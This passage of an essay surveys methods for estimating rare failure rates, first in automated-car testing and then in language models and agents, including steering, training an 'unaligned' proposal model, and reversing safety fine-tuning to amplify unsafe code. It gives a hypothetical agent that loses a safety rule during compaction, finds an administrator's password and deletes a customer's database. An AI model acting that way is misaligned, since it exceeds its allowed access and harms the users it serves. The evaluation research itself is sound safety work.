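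With so few cases, the weights strongly affect the result. Qian and colleagues describe two imaginary cars that each fail five of the 118 tests. The car that fails rare situations has an estimated crash rate 0.0001 times the human rate, while the one that fails common situations has a rate about 14 times the human rate. The lower figure is hard to take seriously because some of the cases represent more than 2% of all driving, and passing one fifteen-second test is very little evidence about how often a car crashes in such driving, when humans crash only about once in 370,000 miles.

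Regulators would have to decide whether estimates like these are good enough. *Development of Test Cases for Automated Vehicle Driving Safety Assessment* describes assessment and certification as commonly using defined scenarios, refined step by step into test cases with every condition fixed. Converting the results into a crash rate also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs. Feng told Tsinghua University that this research would be critical for the manufacturers, governments and insurers who will decide whether automated cars are ready. In 2026, Qian and colleagues still described regulators as possible future users of a shared library of cases.

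### What the method needs

The weights depend on f, the distribution of ordinary driving, so any error in f causes an error in the estimate. Dangerous cases are in the tail of that distribution, where there are few recordings. Huang and colleagues warn that a single curve fitted to all the data will mostly follow normal driving and may describe the tail badly, so they fitted the tail separately.

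The effect may be large. The figures in the 2016 study imply about one crash per 150,000 closing cut-ins, and those in the 2017 study imply about one per 1.4 million, although both studies used the same recordings. Differences between the simulated cars could explain some of this ninefold gap, but the fitted tails are an obvious possible cause. More simulation wouldn't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because each study's method could estimate its own number to any desired precision.

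The recordings also limit what f can cover. The 2021 study used only motorway driving in daylight on dry roads, so its crash rates don't apply to driving at night or on wet roads.

The definition of failure has to be clear enough for a program to apply to every test. A crash is easy to define because two vehicles either touch or they don't. A conflict is harder to define, since moving the edge of the zone from 30 feet to 20 would change the rate. People might reasonably disagree about which distance is right, and therefore about how safe the car is.

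The tester must also be able to identify and change the few variables that make a case dangerous. The driving studies mostly alter the positions and movements of other vehicles. They would not reveal that a car brakes for shadows unless the simulation included shadows and someone had measured how often shadows occur.

### When testers can skip the quiet miles

The 170-fold saving in the lane-change study also depends on the assumption that a car is in the same condition at every cut-in, however far it has driven. This holds for the simulated car because it starts every test afresh, but it may not hold for a real one. The Patriot battery at Dhahran would have tracked a Scud correctly in its first hour, so a test that skipped the 99 quiet hours before the attack would have found nothing wrong. A car's computer could have a similar clock error or a memory leak, and its brakes could be hot after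 a long descent.

Oversampling can't correct for failures that emerge only after long running if every test case uses a freshly started car, because the set of cases doesn't include them. Suppose a car crashes in five cut-ins per million during its first six hours of running and in 50 per million after that, and a quarter of all cut-ins happen after the six-hour mark. The true rate is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 50, or about 16 per million. A tester who uses a freshly started car for every case will estimate five per million, however many cut-ins the test includes.

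The longer tests in the 2023 study reduce this problem but don't remove it. A 25-kilometre drive takes perhaps 15 or 20 minutes, so it can expose problems that build up within that time, but not those that take a working day to develop. The network receives only the positions and speeds of the traffic, so it can't detect that a car has become more vulnerable for some other reason, and it would treat the same traffic alike in the first minute and the tenth hour.

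A tester can check the assumption by running a car, or an accurate simulation of its software, through ten uneventful hours, saving its state, and then running the same set of dangerous cut-ins from the saved state and from a fresh one. If the crash rates agree, there is some reason to skip the quiet hours, at least up to ten. If they differ, x has to include running time, and the tester also needs to know how often cut-ins happen at each running time and to have realistic saved states for each, which take long runs to produce.

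The assumption is doubtful for a language-model agent, because the record of its uneventful steps stays in its context until compaction removes it.

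## Estimating rare language-model failures from amplified ones

To use importance sampling on automated cars, researchers had to estimate from recorded traffic how often each dangerous situation occurs. Probabilities are much easier to calculate for a language model's output. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the exact probability of that output.

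A tester can therefore alter a model so that it fails more often and still calculate the likelihood ratio exactly. Suppose a dangerous command consists of three tokens. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, and the altered model gives them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The likelihood ratio is (0.01/0.4) × (0.5/0.6) × (0.9/0.9), or about 0.021, so each occurrence of the command in the altered model's output counts as 0.021 of a failure. If an agent's tools respond in the same way to both models, the probabilities of their replies cancel, and the tester doesn't need to know them.

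### Searching for inputs that cause failures

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models had only one, two or four layers and always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. The inputs were random token strings of eight kinds, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words. They tested methods for estimating how often a model would output a particular token. To establish the true rates, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 model runs, so direct sampling would rarely have produced the target token.

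Importance sampling, which made inputs that favour the target more common, generally gave the best estimates. A second approach extrapolated from the model's internal activity. It split the activity for each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned 65,536 real cases into over four billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton remained interested in this approach because importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no input that causes the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happens with the rarest targets.

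Searching the inputs works well when failures cluster around particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used templates of school mathematics problems with replaceable names and numbers, and found that a single value often accounted for most of a model's mistakes. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems containing the fraction 2/7. The model would calculate 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

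The researchers used the cross-entropy method, as in the lane-change studies, to draw failure-causing values more often. This needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than drawing every value equally often. "Five nines" means 99.999% success, or a 0.001% failure rate, but the models in these tests failed on roughly 0.01% to 0.1% of problems. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to check. They also calculated these rates as if every value were equally likely, which is probably not true of the problems real users ask.

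### Training a model to fail more often

With a fixed prompt, a model that draws its tokens at random may fail only once in a million attempts. To estimate such a rate, the tester has to change the model instead of the input. Angell and co-authors did this by steering, or adding a direction to the model's internal activity to make a behaviour more likely. They used labelled examples to choose the direction and its strength, then reweighted the outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with a probability of about one in 10,000. Steering is harder to use for rarer failures because the tester needs examples first.

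Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs no such examples. It trains a copy of the model to serve as the proposal distribution. If the failure is that a certain word appears, each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current copy.
2. Calculate how probable the word was at each position, whether or not it appeared.
3. Adjust the copy to raise that probability, with a penalty for moving away from the original model at any token.
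4. Strengthen the penalty if the likelihood ratios have become too uneven, and relax it otherwise.

After 300 rounds, the researchers stop training, draw fresh outputs from the copy and reweight them. The penalty matters because a word can appear in many different sentences. A copy that learned to write only one of them would produce the word constantly but miss most of the ways the original model produces it, so the estimate would usually be too low.

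The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). The rarest events had a probability of about one in a billion. The table compares how many GPT-2 Small outputs are needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The first row gives averages over ten words.

| Event | Probability | Outputs with direct sampling | Outputs after training | Reduction in computing, including training |
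|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word within 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 950 times |
| Three words in order within 10 tokens | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order within 10 tokens | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common words in order within 10 tokens | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | None (about 60 times more computing) |

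For single words in the range of the first row, the average reduction was more than 800-fold at every output length and level of accuracy shown. The reduction is much smaller when a failure requires several things to happen, as many agent failures do. When failures are fairly common, the method needs more outputs than direct sampling because its 300 rounds of training use 38,400 outputs.

### A dial for the failure rate

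Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) comes closest to the stress-lifetime relations that engineers use for heat and voltage. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) illustrates the method with Qwen3-8B, which had to write an expression that checks whether two secret codes match. An ordinary comparison is unsafe because the time it takes can reveal part of the secret. After extra training taught the model to use a safer function, 2,000 attempts would typically show no failures. That isn't enough to tell whether the training made failures rarer, because the model also failed very rarely before it.

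The tester can calculate how the extra training changed the probability of each token, then reverse and exaggerate that change. A dial setting α controls how far. At α = −1 the model is the trained one, at α = 0 it is the model before the extra training, and higher settings go further in the unsafe direction. For each possible next token,

log p_α = log p_0 + α(log p_0 − log p_−1) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If training cut the odds of an unsafe token against a safe one by a factor of three, each unit on the dial multiplies those odds by three. At a setting of 4.5, they are about 420 times as high as in the trained model.

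The tester next chooses a dial setting for the measurement. A high setting produces plenty of failures, but one that is too high distorts the result. ALE generates a small batch of outputs at each of many settings and calculates how far each batch departs from the original model. This roughly shows how the failure rate changes with the setting, without anyone having to label failures. The tester then picks the highest setting before the failure rate's rise starts to level off, and labels one batch of about 1,000 outputs there.

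Over a certain range, the logarithm of the failure rate is roughly linear in the dial setting. The tester extends the line back to the normal model, much as an engineer extends an Arrhenius line from a hot oven to room temperature. The straight line is an observation in both cases, and the formula for single tokens doesn't guarantee that the failure rate of whole outputs will follow one.

An engineer needs at least two temperatures to find the slope, but ALE needs only one setting. For every failing output, the tester can calculate how quickly its probability changes as the dial turns. The average of these rates over the failures is the slope of the line:

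d log P / dα = average over failures of (d log p_α(output) / dα).

In the example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (about 12%) failed at a setting of 4.5. Suppose for illustration that the slope is 1.5. The trained model is 5.5 units away, so its estimated failure rate is 0.12 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. As with an activation energy, a small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimate. If the true slope is 10% lower, the true failure rate is 2.3 times the estimate.

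ALE builds on a method Pernice and Aranguri described in May 2026, which measures the failure rate at several settings between a model and a less safe variant, then fits a line to the measurements. When Reichherzer and colleagues tried this method with the same number of labels as ALE, divided among four settings, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 2.1. With ALE, which uses a single batch, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.35.

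ALE estimated 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the rate the researchers found by direct sampling. This is good evidence that ALE is accurate for the model and tasks tested, but all the tests used versions of Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also needs the token probabilities of two versions of a model, which outside testers usually can't get for commercial models.

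The dial also has no fixed scale. One unit is a different amount of change after each round of extra training, so a setting of 4.5 can't be carried over to another model the way an engineer can use 125 °C for many kinds of chip. The line relates failure rates per output at different settings, and these can't be converted into lengths of a run. In the illustration, failures are nearly 4,000 times as common at 4.5 as in the trained model, but one output at that setting isn't equivalent to 4,000 steps of an ordinary run.

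### Where the estimates go wrong

A failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the line must flatten as the dial goes up. A tester who measures where it flattens will find too shallow a slope and overestimate the normal failure rate. In one experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues measured one unit above ALE's chosen setting, and only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. When they measured two units below that setting, four targets had no estimate, but 29 of the other 31 estimates were within that range. ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the outputs in its batch fail.

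The tester can check the line by reweighting the same failures with ordinary importance sampling. Reweighting doesn't assume a straight line, but it can count only the kinds of failure that the altered model produces. In a separate experiment with importance sampling, the researchers moved the dial three units past ALE's setting. The typical estimate was off by a factor of only 1.33, but one was 283 times too low. At two units past ALE's setting, a single piece of code had supplied 99% of that estimate of the normal model's failure rate. At three units, the altered model failed often, but that piece of code didn't appear in the batch.

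This is the same problem as a masked failure mode in a hot oven. Another case involved a function that reads YAML files and has to reject malicious ones. In direct sampling of two late versions of the model, every failing program used the safe method to read the file but didn't handle an error. The altered model produced few or none of these programs. ALE's extrapolated estimate was still 0.86 times the true rate for one version, but only 0.12 times for the next, one training step later. The first estimate may have been accurate partly by luck, since ALE extrapolated the rate of one kind of failure to predict another.

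### How weights grow over a long run

These methods rely on exact weights, which become more uneven as outputs get longer. The average weight under the proposal is always 1, so the average squared weight measures this unevenness. If it is 2.7, then 1,000 weighted outputs give roughly the same precision as 370 unweighted ones. When the steps in an output are independent, the average squared weight for the whole output is the product of the averages for each step.

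Suppose the average squared weight at each step is 1.05. This corresponds to a fairly modest change, such as a proposal that makes a fair coin land heads 61% of the time.

| Altered steps | Average squared weight |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

After 1,000 such coin flips, the median weight is about 4 in 100 billion, but the average is still 1 because a few weights are enormous, as in the tests of long drives. An estimate from any practical number of runs would therefore usually be far too low.

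Although only failing runs count towards the estimate, changing the probabilities at a step unrelated to the failure still adds noise to the weight of every failing run. Yang and colleagues describe how even modest differences at single tokens can build up in this way. Their tests on single words needed about 350 outputs for 10 tokens, 255 for 30 and 1,100 for 50, so the weights stayed manageable. The penalty probably helped by keeping most tokens close to their original probabilities. But 50 tokens are only about 40 words, and an agent may write a million tokens in a long run. To keep the average squared weight at 2.7 over a million altered tokens, the average squared weight for each token could be no more than about 1.000001.

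The driving researchers dealt with this by altering very few decisions. If a tester changes only 20 of an agent's 1,000 steps, the total in the example stays at 2.7. A tester can see which nearby vehicle is dangerous to a car at a given moment, but choosing which 20 steps to change for an agent is much harder, because a mistake at step 40 may cause a failure at step 900.

### Copying the runs that get closer to failure

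Splitting avoids the problem by leaving the model unchanged. The tester starts many ordinary runs, pauses them at intervals, copies the ones that seem closer to failure, and drops some of the others. Each copy gets a share of the original run's weight.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database only after it loses a safety rule during compaction and then finds an administrator's password. One run in 20 loses the rule, one in 20 of those finds the password, and one in 25 of those deletes the database, so the overall rate is one in 10,000. If a tester starts 1,000 runs, about 50 will lose the rule. The tester can copy those 50 to make 1,000 again, and about 50 of the copies will find the password. If the tester copies these to make another 1,000, about 40 will delete the database. The estimated rate is 50/1,000 × 50/1,000 × 40/1,000, or one in 10,000. If the copies behave independently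 once they separate, the error is typically about 25%. Direct sampling would need about 160,000 complete runs for the same precision.

The weights change only when the tester copies or drops a run, so they don't depend on how many tokens the agent writes in between, whether a stage lasts ten steps or 10,000.

Weighted Ensemble, a form of splitting first developed for protein simulations, applies this idea to partial outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extends many partial texts by a few tokens, sorts them into groups by how likely they seem to lead to a failure, and gives each group about the same number of copies while keeping the group's total weight unchanged. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but poor groups make it very noisy.

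The researchers tested this with a small model that writes children's stories and estimated how often one prompt led to a toxic story. The rate was about 1.2 in 100,000. A gain below 1 means the method needs more samples than direct sampling.

| How the program grouped partial stories | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By how toxic the story was so far | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activity at first, then by toxicity | Up to 2.16 |

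A toxicity score measures whether a story is already toxic, but early in a story the program has to predict whether it will become toxic. The model's internal activity seems to contain some information about that. The best version only halved the number of samples needed, a much smaller reduction than Iterative Unalignment achieved on single words, though the events and models were different. The reference rate comes from about a million ordinary stories, of which only about 13 were toxic, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter.

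Weighted Ensemble lets evaluators reuse its samples if they later change the definition of a failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, the best versions of the method used the same stories to give estimates within about 2% of the reference rate. Two methods that had tuned their proposals to the old threshold gave estimates about 60% too low.

A long agent run may have better measures of progress toward failure than a story does. In the database example, the tester could count the safety rules missing from the latest summary and check whether the agent has the password. But some failures have no warning signs to measure. If an agent has the same one-in-a-million chance of deleting the database at every step, no run is closer to failure than any other, so splitting saves no computation.

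Splitting also reduces the number of runs without shortening any of them. If the agent usually loses the rule after 200 hours, the tester still has to wait 200 hours before making the first useful copies. The tester must be able to copy everything that affects the rest of the run, which is easy for a context or a folder of files but impossible for a person, such as a supplier waiting for an email.

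### Splitting inputs and internal states

Other researchers have applied splitting, which they usually call subset simulation or multilevel splitting, to prompts or to a model's internal activity instead of partial outputs. Parulekar and Liu's method moves through possible patterns of internal activity towards those that produce the target token. This avoids many of the zero estimates that come from searching inputs, but its accuracy is limited by how well the fitted model describes which patterns are normal.

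*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often users get a model to break its safety rules. Subset simulation traditionally needs an expert to design the measure of progress, but how close a conversation is to a violation has no obvious measure. *SCARCE* instead uses labelled examples to build a score from the internal activity of a second model that checks conversations for safety. It then corrects for the score's mistakes, using labelled data to find how many high-scoring cases are real violations and how many violations score high. The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the real error could be considerably larger. The method also needs labelled violations, which may not exist for a failure nobody has seen yet.

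*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), describes a version that needs only a model's replies. It used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. The prompts come from a procedure that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, so they don't resemble a sample of what people type.

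### Users, labels and longer outputs

None of these methods provides the distribution of users. Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't show how common a behaviour is in deployment. In *SCARCE*, the tester chooses the share of hostile users. Iterative Unalignment, ALE and Weighted Ensemble each estimate a rate for a given prompt or set of prompts.

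A precise failure rate for a typical prompt can miss most of the risk. Suppose a model fails once in a million attempts on nearly all prompts, but 10% of the time on one prompt in 10,000. About nine in ten of its failures come from the unusual prompts. The openings of real conversations, which OpenAI used in its replay tests, would be a better starting point. But training a separate proposal for each of 10,000 openings, at 38,400 outputs each, would take 384 million outputs. An agent also needs realistic files, tools and people to work with.

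Small mistakes in deciding which outputs are failures also matter when failures are rare. If a program wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, a true failure rate of one in 100,000 will appear to be 11 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues mostly tested for particular words because a program can recognise them with certainty and calculate accurate reference rates. To check a one-in-a-billion probability for a more realistic failure to within about 10%, they would have needed around 100 billion ordinary outputs.

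The outputs in these tests were also short. Yang and colleagues used 10 to 50 tokens, with 10 for single words on Gemma-2. Reichherzer and colleagues stopped at 48 tokens for short expressions and 160 for the YAML function. In the compaction experiments described earlier, even the setting that compacted most often did so only once the context held 160,000 tokens.

Short outputs could still help estimate failure rates in long runs if they start from realistic late states. A tester could save an agent's context after 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 ordinary steps and use each as the prompt for ALE or Iterative Unalignment. The weights would cover only the next output, so they would not build up over the earlier steps. Comparing the estimates would show whether the hazard changes with the agent's age. As with other software, the tester would need saved states from several long runs.

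For some failures, the tester wouldn't need an altered model. Yang and colleagues got their reference rates for single words by adding up the word's probability at each position in ordinary outputs, stopping if it appeared. In survival analysis terms, they summed the hazard at each step. An output contributes to this sum even if the word never appears, and no weights build up, so the same calculation should work over thousands of steps. It is simple for a single forbidden word, but an agent can delete a database with many different commands, and the tester would need the probability of all of them.
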